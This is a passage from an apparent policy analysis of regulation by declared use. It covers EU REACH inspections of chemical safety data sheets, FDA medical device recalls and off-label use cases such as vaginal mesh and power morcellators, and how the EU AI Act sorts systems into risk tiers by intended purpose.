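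Krause and colleagues contacted 302 companies and associations. They sent reminders, extended the deadline and offered interviews instead of the long questionnaire, but only nine (about 3%) completed the survey. The respondents were one association, one manufacturer, two distributors and five downstream users, one of which said it did not use D4. None of the eight importers replied.

Most of the nine respondents said they knew the hazards of D4 well enough, and all the downstream users said they understood their legal role. But one user received data sheets only on request, one distributor neither received nor asked for updates, and two respondents thought the industry as a whole knew the hazards only partly. No respondent uploaded a data sheet, so the researchers had to find some online. They concluded that they could not identify any systematic problem, which is the right conclusion given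 only nine answers.

The missing responses are harder to interpret. The survey ran from November to January, when companies are busy, and several associations said they did not deal with single substances or that D4 was not a priority for their members. Some companies did not use it. A few misunderstood the survey and asked which of their products the researchers had bought. The researchers could not determine whether companies that had never heard of D4 did not use it or used it without knowing, in which case it could still reach rivers.

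### Data sheets in 2023

The Forum returned to data sheets after new requirements took effect. In 2023, inspectors in 28 countries checked more than 2,500 sheets in a project called REF-11, and this time they also assessed part of the content.

Inspectors found that 35% of the data sheets did not comply. Delivery was good, as in REF-5, with suppliers providing a data sheet in about 96% of the cases where they had to. But in a podcast about the project, ECHA reported that 27% of the data sheets had information that inspectors considered incorrect or implausible, and 18% lacked exposure scenarios that the law required. Common faults included missing advice on protective equipment and the wrong hazard classification. Firms start their risk assessments from this classification, so an error in it can affect the whole assessment.

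Some faults concerned the new rules. Among data sheets that needed the information, 67% lacked details of nanoforms (very small particles of a substance) and 48% lacked information on hormone disruption, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the agency's press release. One in six lacked information required by authorisation decisions, the permits at issue in the chromium cases.

ECHA compares the 35% failure rate with 52% in the 2011–12 project and 48% in a project about twenty years ago. The chair of the working group, Abdulqadir Mohamad Suleiman, advised taking the comparison "with a pinch of salt", since each project checked different things and the rules had changed. The improvement is probably real, because the rate fell even though the newer rules demand more. But ECHA's Maciej Baranski pointed out that suppliers of mixtures had been writing data sheets since 1991 and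 were still making the same basic mistakes.

The figures do not support Suleiman's further claim that a third of workers may therefore be unable to use the substances safely. A data sheet that omits a new entry on nanoforms counts as non-compliant even if its advice on gloves and ventilation is right. One faulty data sheet may also go to a single workshop while another goes to thousands, so faults in 35% of data sheets could affect far more or far fewer than 35% of workers.

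### The files behind the data sheets

An exposure scenario depends on the safe level, which depends on the studies in the registration dossier. ECHA screens every new dossier for completeness. Staff check some parts by hand, including the chemical safety report, but ECHA says they only confirm that the required information is there and do not assess its quality. REF-5 had the same limit.

ECHA examines the content of dossiers in compliance checks, which reach fewer dossiers. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that ECHA checked 15,500 registrations between 2009 and 2024, or 23% of those submitted. For substances registered at 100 tonnes a year or more, the share was 34%. In 2024 ECHA made 313 checks covering almost 2,000 registrations. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data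 in 2025* (2026) reports 214 checks covering about 1,200 registrations in 2025.

The 214 checks led to 208 requests for more data, almost one per check. ECHA chooses which substances to check, so the rate among unchecked substances may be lower. It also received 241 replies, some to requests from earlier years, and judged 70% of them sufficient. It urged national authorities to act on the remaining 72 or so.

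ECHA checked 1,200 registrations in 2025, covering 196 substances. At that pace, it would need more than 40 years to check the roughly 52,000 registrations it had not reached by the end of 2024. It does not need to check them all, because companies that register the same substance usually share data, and one request can improve several dossiers. According to an EU Transition Pathways notice on ECHA's latest five-year report, dossiers have improved, but many substances still await full evaluation.

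### Claims to be an intermediate

Companies that register a substance as an intermediate may submit a much shorter dossier if they keep it strictly contained, but ECHA cannot check the containment remotely. Inspectors checked these claims in 2019 as part of a wider project on registration.

They checked 226, accepted 194 and rejected 32 (14%), according to ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020). In 44 cases, about one in five, the company did not keep the substance under strictly controlled conditions.

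These two counts do not match. Inspectors accepted registrations from at least 12 companies that did not have strict containment. Some of these companies may also have filed a full registration, which does not depend on containment, and 13 registrations in the project combined both types. In other cases, inspectors may have applied the rules differently.

As is common, countries chose whom to inspect, which weakens the sample. Inspectors also did 334 of the project's 1,420 checks entirely at a desk, so some verdicts on containment may rest on documents. Still, the project tests REACH's reliance on declared use more directly than most of the evidence, because inspectors compared what a company had declared about its use with what it did. Most declarations were accurate, but a failure rate of 14% to 20% is high for a category in which the declaration replaces most of the safety data.

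### What inspections changed

In fairness to the firms and the authorities, most companies had set up the systems that REACH asks for. In REF-5, 90% of the suppliers had a system for sending out data sheets and 80% had one for handling information from customers. Among users that received exposure scenarios, 79% had procedures for putting the conditions into practice. Data sheets are imperfect elsewhere too. A 2022 study by Brody and colleagues, which Krause and colleagues summarise, found no warning on 21% of data sheets for chemicals that harm reproduction, compared with 10% of those from Europe.

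Inspections also led to corrections, mostly through persuasion. After REF-5, the authorities took 665 measures over 296 infringements. Of those measures, 477 were verbal or written advice and 28 were fines. The authorities prosecuted nobody. About two-thirds of the follow-up work was complete by April 2018. They were tougher in the 2019 registration project, making 36 criminal complaints or referrals to prosecutors among 180 cases. This may be because it is easier to prove that a registration is missing than that ventilation advice is too vague.

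Advice usually leads to better documents, but none of these projects measured whether it makes workshops safer. Inspectors counted papers and procedures and took no air samples for their reports. *Joint session Update on Forum* (2025), a Fecc presentation to Europe's chemical distributors, describes REF-15, a Forum project planned for 2026 to 2028 that comes closer to measuring safety. REACH inspectors will work with workplace safety inspectors to check whether companies apply the protective measures as well as whether they hold the data sheets.

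## Recalls and harm when devices were used beyond their class

REACH inspectors mostly checked documents. Medical device records are better evidence of actual harm, because firms recall faulty products and have to report serious injuries to FDA. In the US, a recall is any action to correct or remove a device that breaks FDA's rules, so it can mean changing a label or taking the product off the market. FDA puts a recall in class I if the device could well cause serious injury or death, and in class III if it probably won't hurt anyone. Devices themselves are classed in the opposite order, with class III the riskiest, so it is clearer to call a class I recall a serious recall.

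### Serious recalls by route to market

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) looked up how each device in the 113 serious recalls that FDA listed from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through the 510(k) route and approved 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Another eight (7%) were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the lighter routes were letting dangerous products through.

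According to Claims Journal's *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (2011), FDA's spokeswoman called this "not surprising", since most products go through 510(k). She added that most of the 19,000 devices cleared in those years had caused no problems. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, called recalls a flawed way to judge the programme. Zuckerman and Nissen were not neutral either, since she worked for an advocacy group and he was an outspoken critic of official oversight of product safety.

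Zuckerman also argued that no 510(k) device should ever have a serious recall, because the route is for devices of low or moderate risk. This is a stronger argument than the one based on the 71% figure. However, a 2012 review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, notes that 13 of the 80 devices were in class III. FDA had not yet required full applications for some older types of class III device, so they could still use the 510(k) route.

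Whether 71% is high depends on what share of devices takes each route. The table compares Zuckerman's recall figures with approximate shares from the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Minor routes make up the remainder.

| Route to market | Share of new devices | Share of serious recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | 1% | 19% |
| 510(k) clearance | about 33% | 71% |
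| Exempt from review | 67% | 7% |

By these figures, approved devices were about nine times as likely as cleared ones to have a serious recall, and cleared devices were about twenty times as likely as exempt ones. The shares come from different counts, so the ranking is more reliable than the multiples.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for all 28,556 devices that came to market by the two main routes, approval and 510(k) clearance, from 2008 to 2017. After nine years, 32% of approved devices had had any recall, against 13% of cleared ones. For serious recalls the figures were about 6% and 1%. Cleared devices still made up 97% of all recalled devices, because 99% of the devices had come through 510(k).

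Their method probably exaggerates the gap. FDA counts an approved device as one product even if its maker modifies it dozens of times, whereas a significant change to a cleared device needs a new 510(k) and counts as a new device. FDA also watches approved devices more closely after sale and so finds more faults. Still, pacemakers would cause more problems than tongue depressors under any rules, and the results suggest that FDA's classes rank devices roughly by danger.

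### A clearance is not a finding of safety

In 2009, FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) process. The committee studied the law's history, FDA's practice and the available data on devices after sale. It concluded that 510(k) is, with some exceptions, "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness" of devices. The process compares a new device with an older one, its predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. Nobody assessed the individual devices at the start of most of these chains. The committee thought that adjusting the process could not fix this, and it advised FDA to gather the information needed for a new system and Congress to enact one.

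The same committee did not believe that there was a public-health crisis, partly because doctors had used the older devices for decades. But it had also found the data on devices after sale too poor to support confident conclusions, so its view is less reassuring than it sounds.

In *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), the cardiologist William Maisel found that 91.5% of devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 had not been recalled within six years of clearance.

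FDA rejected the IOM report's main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of FDA's device centre, said the agency should not eliminate the 510(k) process, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. AdvaMed also rejected the report.

### Devices that descend from recalled ones

If a flaw can pass down a chain of equivalence, devices with troubled predecessors should have more recalls. Everhart, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), using 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. They used software to extract the predicates (earlier devices) that each application cited, then checked for recalls in the two most serious classes through the end of 2020. Of the devices, 4,007 (11.4%) had such a recall.

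Devices that cited at least three predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none (margin of error 2.8 to 15.8 points). Only 0.8% of devices cited that many, and 94% cited no predicate under recall. Devices that cited more predicates, or newer ones, also had more recalls.

Maisel had already seen the link with the number of predicates and warned against reading much into it. An application that cites many predicates often covers many products, such as a whole family of laboratory tests, any of which can go wrong. Everhart's team did not want to abolish the route either. One member, Pinar Karaca-Mandic, told the University of Minnesota that the route "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance.

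*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in the same issue of *JAMA*, found a larger effect for the most serious recalls. It examined 156 devices that had serious recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of those with identifiable predicates, 44% had relied on a predicate that also had a serious recall. Devices authorised using such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a serious recall. Some of this increase is expected because devices of the same family do the same dangerous jobs, and neither study can distinguish an inherited flaw from a shared risk.

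### Recalls of devices with AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, which the researchers estimate is about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

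Maisel's data suggest that the difference is mainly in timing. After one year, 96.6% of the AI-enabled devices had not been recalled, compared with 98.4% of the 510(k) devices he tracked. After five years, the figures were 91.8% and 92.6%. The two groups come from different decades, so the comparison is rough.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without published clinical validation as for those with it, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. They suspect that investors push for early launches. But public companies may also sell to more hospitals, which would make each fault more likely to be noticed, and the study did not adjust for the number of users.

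A later study supports the finding on validation only weakly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which 43 had recalls. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, but estimates that accounted for other features were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

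They also looked at usage problems, where people do not use a device as its maker expected. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 had recalls (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). This is the only one of the recall studies to touch directly on actual use. The numbers are small, though, and a recall can prompt people to send in reports.

### What recall counts leave out

Suppose the FDA has cleared 100 models of infusion pump and approved 10 models of heart implant, and that firms recall 10 of the pump models and 3 of the implant models. Pumps account for 77% of the recalls, but an implant model was three times as likely to be recalled. Suppose also that hospitals used each recalled pump model on 500 patients, while surgeons put one of the recalled implant models into 50,000 people. That implant model exposed ten times as many people as all the recalled pumps together.

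Dubin and colleagues accounted for the number of models and how long each had been on sale, but not for how often doctors used each device, because they had no data on it. Recalls also differ in importance within a grade. Dubin and colleagues point out that the DePuy ASR, a metal hip implant, did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, although FDA graded the stapler's recall as more serious.

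For products that people use in unplanned ways, the causes of recalls matter more. In Maisel's analysis, 29% of recalls came from manufacturing errors and 28% from designs that did not perform as intended. Most of the others involved bad components, poorly controlled changes or staff mistakes. None of these categories covers a device that works as designed but is used in the wrong organ or patient.

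Recall counts can miss serious harm, as they did in gynaecology. Dubin's team counted 708 devices in obstetrics and gynaecology, of which 31 had recalls, none of them serious. The specialty had less than half the recall risk of orthopaedics. Yet two of the worst device scandals of the period, over vaginal mesh and power morcellators, happened in gynaecological surgery. Firms never formally recalled morcellators, and FDA classifies mesh under general surgery, which also had a lower recall risk than orthopaedics.

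### One mesh material in two classes

Surgical mesh is a woven or knitted sheet, often of polypropylene, that reinforces weak tissue. It was on sale before the 1976 device law, and FDA put it in class II. Surgeons use it to repair hernias, and later began using it for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or rectum drops and presses into the vagina. To treat prolapse, they can place the mesh through the abdomen or the vagina.

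This use was not off-label, because from 1992 FDA cleared mesh for prolapse under its general category for surgical mesh. It granted more than 100 such clearances, according to its *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014). But the class was meant for ordinary mesh. One early product for the pelvis, the ProteGen sling, relied for its clearance on a polyester mesh that its maker had developed for hernias and that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. Other pelvic meshes then relied on ProteGen for their own clearance. Such chains are long enough that Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, had to use network analysis to trace recently cleared meshes back to recalled ones.

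FDA's 2014 proposal drew its harm estimates from reviews of published studies. Across 110 studies and 11,785 women, mesh placed through the vagina became exposed through the vaginal wall in 10.3% of patients within a year. Of the women whose exposed mesh was synthetic, 56% needed an operation to cut it out, or about 6 in every 100 patients overall. Some needed two or three. Complications led to further surgery in 7.2% of women after vaginal mesh repair and 1.9% after traditional repair. The true gap may be larger, because researchers followed the mesh patients for 17 months on average and the others for 32.

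FDA issued its first warning in October 2008, after more than 1,000 reports of harm. In September 2011 an expert panel recommended class III for vaginal prolapse mesh, and in January 2012 FDA began ordering makers to study their products. FDA proposed the move to class III in 2014 and adopted it in January 2016.

Class III covered only prolapse mesh placed through the vagina. About 50 people asked FDA to reclassify mesh for other uses too, including hernia and urinary incontinence, and the agency replied that those uses were outside its proposal. There was evidence for treating incontinence differently, since the average rate of mesh exposure with incontinence slings was about 2% after a year, according to FDA's history of its actions on mesh. The material has the same hazard in both operations, but the risk depends on where and how a surgeon places it.

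About 50 more people wanted a ban, a recall or a halt to all use of mesh. FDA explained in *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016) that the law requires more evidence for those steps. To ban a device, FDA must find an "unreasonable and substantial risk", and to order a recall, it must find that serious harm is reasonably probable. To move a device into class III, it only has to show that nobody has established the device's safety and that the device may present an unreasonable risk. Reclassification was therefore the strongest action FDA could take while the evidence was incomplete.

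The reclassification had nearly the same effect as a ban. FDA gave makers until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval, and mesh products for prolapse of the rear vaginal wall left the market. The makers of the three remaining products applied. In April 2019 FDA rejected the applications and ordered the products off sale because the data did not meet its advisers' standard, which was proof that mesh worked better after three years than a repair without it.

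The studies that FDA had ordered reported results in 2021 and 2022. After three years, the last mesh products were about as effective and about as safe as repair without mesh. FDA kept its position, because mesh can still erode and an equal result does not justify that extra risk. This judgement is defensible, but these studies suggest less danger than the older reviews did.

### Bile duct stents in leg arteries

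A biliary stent is a small metal tube that holds open a blocked bile duct, often in a patient with advanced cancer. The FDA cleared these stents for that use as class II devices. Doctors also put them into clogged arteries, mostly in the legs, where a stent must withstand years of bending and a clot can do serious damage. A stent sold for arteries needs premarket approval.

In 2004 Cordis, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a biliary stent after 16 reports of malfunctions or injuries from use in blood vessels. Nine patients suffered injuries, including a coma and a seizure, according to Medtech Insight's *J&J biliary stent recall* (2004). The company said it regretted not warning more strongly against off-label use.

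In October 2006, an FDA official publicly criticised the industry for supporting off-label use of biliary stents (Medtech Insight, *FDA Official Scolds Industry For Supporting Off-Label Use Of Biliary Stents*, 2006). According to Medtech Insight, FDA was concerned that this use had got out of control, and it called in the manufacturers to discuss how to prevent off-label marketing. FDA reviewers had found that biliary stents and one type of heart catheter made up most of the devices with a likely and possibly harmful off-label use (The Gray Sheet, *FDA Off-Label Use Concerns Focus On Biliary Stents, Mapping Catheters*).

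MDedge reported that Maisel counted 1,036 malfunctions and 561 injuries or other clinical events linked to biliary stents in reports to FDA from 2003 to 2006. Doctors put about a million of the stents into arteries and other vessels outside the heart in those years, so there were roughly 16 reports for every 10,000 such implants. The true rate of problems was probably higher, because many events go unreported. Maisel concluded that the stents caused far more problems in blood vessels than in bile ducts.

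The FDA responded by limiting what it cleared. It later renewed this policy in guidance that cited the lack of safety data for bile duct stents in blood vessels, according to MedTech Dive. Challenging the marketing was harder. A former sales representative sued the manufacturer Abbott for promoting bile duct stents for use in leg arteries, in a case worth up to $1 billion, but Abbott won in 2016.

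### Morcellators and hidden cancer

A laparoscopic power morcellator uses a spinning blade to cut tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a keyhole incision. Surgeons used it to remove fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, or the womb itself. FDA cleared the first one in 1991 and had cleared 25 submissions by 2014, according to *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

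The surgeons were mostly using the device as its makers intended. The danger depended on the patient. A few growths that look like fibroids are sarcomas, a cancer that is hard to diagnose before surgery, and the blade can scatter the cancer through the abdomen. FDA received reports of this in late 2013. In April 2014 it warned against using the device on fibroids and said the cancer was more common than earlier estimates had suggested.

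In 2014, FDA put the share of women undergoing fibroid surgery who have a hidden sarcoma at about one in 350. The Cancer Letter's *GAO report* (2017) gives the same figure for women whose cancer is made worse by morcellation, but the device harms fewer women than that, because not every hidden cancer spreads and some would have spread anyway. FDA's *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators* reports that women with a hidden sarcoma lived free of disease for less time after power morcellation than after other methods, though it notes that the studies have limitations.

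In November 2014 FDA recommended two formal warnings against use, one of them for tissue known or suspected to be cancerous. Maisel, by then the FDA device centre's chief scientist, said that the "vast majority" of women should not have the procedure, according to MPO's *FDA Issues Warning on Power Morcellators* (2014). Some medical groups thought FDA had overstated the risk and asked it to soften its position. Three years later FDA reviewed newer research and reached a similar estimate of the risk, The Hospitalist reported.

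GAO's evidence suggested that injuries were poorly reported, though the agency made no recommendations. Reporting depends on someone connecting an injury to a device. After morcellation, the surgeon sees a patient who recovers quickly, and a cancer specialist may see her months later without knowing which instrument the surgeon used.

### Surgical robots and mastectomy

A surgical robot holds instruments that a surgeon steers from a console. FDA first cleared the best-known one, the da Vinci, for general keyhole surgery in 2000 and later added specific operations, such as removal of the prostate or womb, but not removal of a breast. Surgeons in Italy described robotic mastectomies in 2015, and some American hospitals began performing them.

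In February 2019 FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating breast cancer. Its reviews had generally looked at complications in the first 30 days, but cancer surgery is judged mainly by whether patients are alive and free of disease years later. FDA repeated the warning in August 2021 but did not change the robots' class.

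When the FDA warned about robotic mastectomy, no good estimate of its harm existed, and the warning drew on evidence from cervical cancer surgery. Ramirez and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open or keyhole surgery. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open group were alive and free of disease, compared with 86% of the keyhole group. This result justified caution but did not show that robotic mastectomy was dangerous, because the trial did not study breast surgery and most of its keyhole surgeons did not use a robot.

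### How long the warnings took

| Device and use | Start of the use | FDA's first public warning | Years to warning | Strongest step by FDA | Years from warning to that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh for prolapse, through the vagina | 1992 (first clearance) | October 2008 | 16 | Class III, January 2016; last products off sale, April 2019 | 7 to class III, 10 to the end of sales |
| Bile duct stents in arteries | 2003 or earlier | October 2006 | at least 3 | Limits on clearances, by 2008 | up to 2 |
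| Morcellators on presumed fibroids | 1991 (first clearance) | April 2014 | 23 | Warnings against most uses, November 2014 | under 1 |
| Robots for mastectomy | 2015 (first published use) | February 2019 | 4 | The same warning, repeated in August 2021 | no stronger step |

With morcellators, almost all of the delay came before anyone told FDA, which then acted within months. More testing before sale might not have caught the problem, because if one patient in 350 has a hidden sarcoma, a trial of 300 women could easily include none.

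FDA had plenty of reports about mesh by 2008 but took seven more years to change its class. More than four of those years came after the agency's expert panel recommended the change. The law requires a proposal, a panel meeting and public comments, but these steps account for only part of that time.

FDA warned about the robots sooner after the use began than it did for the other devices, partly because it did not wait for proof of injury. It acted because evidence for the use was lacking, much as it had with mesh, but this time it used a notice, which it could publish without a panel or a comment period.

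### Splitting the class or changing the label

FDA split surgical mesh into two classes according to use. The split is binding on manufacturers, and it worked quickly once it was in force. FDA had granted more than 100 clearances for prolapse mesh, but manufacturers sought approval for only three products and got it for none. Many of these products were kits with needles and mesh shaped for the vaginal operation, which helped FDA identify them and stop their sale without affecting hernia mesh.

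Putting two uses in separate classes does little when the same device can serve both. Bile duct stents were in class II and stents for arteries needed premarket approval, but doctors put bile duct stents in arteries. For the same reason, the 2016 order does not stop a surgeon from cutting hernia mesh to size for a vaginal repair.

Warnings and labels reach the person who decides how to use the device, and FDA can issue them much sooner. But doctors can ignore them. Cordis told doctors in 2004 to keep its stents out of blood vessels, and two years later FDA still thought the practice was out of control. Surgeons did use morcellators much less after the 2014 warning, but by then patients and their lawyers had heard of the cancer risk, which may have influenced surgeons more than the wording on the label.

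FDA could not have put the morcellator in two classes by operation, because safe and dangerous operations look the same until a pathologist examines the tissue. It instead bases its advice on what the surgeon can know beforehand. FDA tells surgeons not to use the device to remove suspected fibroids in women who are over 50 or past menopause. For other women, it tells surgeons who use the device to cut the tissue inside a containment system, usually a bag. The bag lowers exposure without anyone having to decide whether a particular use is justified, as would the emission limits that the EU proposes for chromium.

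### Patients who gained, and the cost of the top class

Off-label use has also helped many patients, for example with drug-coated stents for the heart's arteries. Marroquin and colleagues (2008) followed 6,551 American patients for a year and found that about half had received their stent for an off-label reason, such as a very long blockage. Among these off-label patients, those given the newer drug-coated stents had fewer repeat procedures than those given bare metal ones, with no significant difference in deaths or heart attacks. The patients were not randomly assigned to a type of stent, so some of the benefit could reflect which patients doctors chose for each type.

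The doctors who put bile duct stents into legs had a reason too. MDedge quoted a complaint that patients had to accept a treatment for which "there is no FDA-approved product". But Medtech Insight reported that this off-label use was holding up trials of stents for the main artery of the thigh, presumably because patients could get a stent without joining a trial. Cook Medical did run a trial, and early results showed no broken stents and no more major complications than with balloon treatment alone.

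Even vaginal mesh had benefits. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* reports a trial of 389 women in which 61% of those with mesh had a successful repair after a year, against 35% of those without. The mesh group also had more bladder injuries and bleeding. In 2016 the FDA acknowledged that mesh might help carefully selected women with severe or recurrent prolapse, but those women can no longer get a product made for the purpose.

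Classifying each device by its riskiest use would avoid the problem of doctors using low-class devices for high-risk purposes, but it would be very expensive. HealthLeaders quotes an estimate from Zuckerman and colleagues that FDA spent $18,200 to review an average 510(k) submission and $870,000 to review a premarket approval. Dubin's team counted about 2,800 clearances a year. At those prices, the reviews would cost FDA about $51 million a year as clearances and $2.4 billion as approvals, not including what manufacturers would spend on trials.

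Much of the burden would fall on patients, because manufacturers often drop a product rather than run trials for it, as most makers of prolapse mesh did. If FDA had moved all surgical mesh into class III in 2016, as some people who wrote to it wanted, hernia patients could have lost products over a danger specific to vaginal surgery. Women who needed slings for incontinence could have lost products too. FDA later compared a newer, smaller type of sling with the traditional one, and over three years the two worked equally well and caused similar rates of harm.

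## How the EU AI Act sorts systems by intended purpose

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, follows device law in assigning an AI system's tier mainly by the use its maker names. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that scores loan applicants. Separate duties apply to the general-purpose models inside such products. Under the Act, the company that puts a system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

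Most of the Act's duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, train it on suitable data, document it, make human oversight possible and assess whether it meets the rules before they sell it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to which systems belong in this tier. It repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" falls outside the intended purpose, much as off-label use does for a medical device.

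### Safety parts of regulated products

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One applies when the system is a safety component of a product such as a toy or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and other EU laws require an outside body to assess that product before sale.

For medical software, the AI tier therefore follows the device class. If the proposed revision of the device regulation moves some software down to class I, that software would normally leave this part of the high-risk tier, even with no amendment to the AI Act.

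Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI's purpose is to save energy, but a fault in it could cause a fire, an explosion or a carbon monoxide build-up, so it may be a safety component.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. Lawmakers wrote that the old definition of a safety component could extend the tier further than the risks justified. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar aims no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The gas controller would still be a safety component, but a feature that suggests recipes on an oven's screen would not. The regulation also took machinery out of most of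 the Act. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of uses

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within those areas, only the uses the annex names are high-risk, and the Commission can add or remove uses only under set conditions.

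The European Commission's draft chapter on the list includes many pairs of similar systems that fall on opposite sides of the line:

| Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport | Also compares the face with a police database |
| Scores a company's credit from its accounts | Scores a person's credit |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker | Ranks jobseekers for an employer |
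| Suggests improvements to a candidate's CV, for the candidate | Scores the CV against the job description, for the recruiter |

Intended purpose easily separates the two systems in each row, provided the maker describes the purpose accurately and customers keep to it. No test of the software's abilities could do so, because both systems use much the same technique.

A provider cannot lower the tier by promising that a person will check the output. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what the system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. American law, by contrast, exempts some decision-support software partly because a doctor can review the basis for each recommendation.

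Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. Providers of hiring or credit software, for example, assess their own systems.

### Exceptions that providers apply to themselves

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if the system fits one of four exceptions. The draft illustrates them with examples, many from hiring:

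| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writes a job description from requirements that a recruiter has set | Chooses the requirements itself |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposes a substantially different result |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Audits anonymous records of past hiring for bias | Also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
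| Preparatory task | Files CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Ranks the applicants |

The system that evaluates recruiters does not qualify for an exception because it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to judge things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise fit an exception. Most tools that score applicants or borrowers therefore cannot use the exceptions.

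The provider makes the assessment alone. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but cut some of the information providers have to enter. Once a provider has validly used an exception, neither it nor its customers have the duties of the high-risk tier.

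There is also no separate check on whether the system is dangerous. In its draft, the Commission accepts that a system meeting one of the conditions may still carry some risk. To compensate, it reads the exceptions narrowly and asks whether the system materially influences a decision. An authority that disagrees with the provider can order it to comply, and can fine a provider that chose the lower tier to avoid the rules.

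The Commission also anticipates that firms will divide a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose one program extracts data from CVs, another compares the data with the job description and a third emails the five best candidates. The first might qualify for an exception if a firm sold it alone. If the three work together to choose whom to interview, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. It treats AI agents that act in sequence the same way. The EU's highest court could let parts of Philips's hospital software fall outside device law because its modules did separate jobs. For AI systems, the Commission exempts a module only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed the decision.

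### When a firm changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or any other business becomes the legal provider of an AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Article 16 of the medical device regulation works similarly for anyone who relabels a device.

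The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. Once these duties apply, authorities will be able to fine providers that neglect them.

A provider that has clearly prohibited others from turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to help a firm that does so anyway. This exemption is fair to a provider that never wanted the use, but it leaves the firm with the full duties of a provider and no right under that rule to the information it needs to carry them out. Under REACH, by contrast, a supplier that declines to support a customer's use must at least explain why in writing.

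Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the AI models and tools inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. It is unclear how this duty fits with a supplier's ban on high-risk use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### How general-purpose AI upset the 2021 proposal

The tiers in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act assumed that each system had a purpose its provider could name. A system that answers almost any question fits poorly into these tiers. If it is high-risk only when its provider states a high-risk purpose, the provider can have no high-risk duties even when many employers use the system to pick staff. But if the possibility of such use is enough, nearly every general-purpose system is high-risk.

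*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each tried to address the limits of sorting AI systems by intended purpose. It attributes the new categories they proposed to the excitement over ChatGPT. That explanation fits the Parliament better than the Council, which adopted its position in early December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release.

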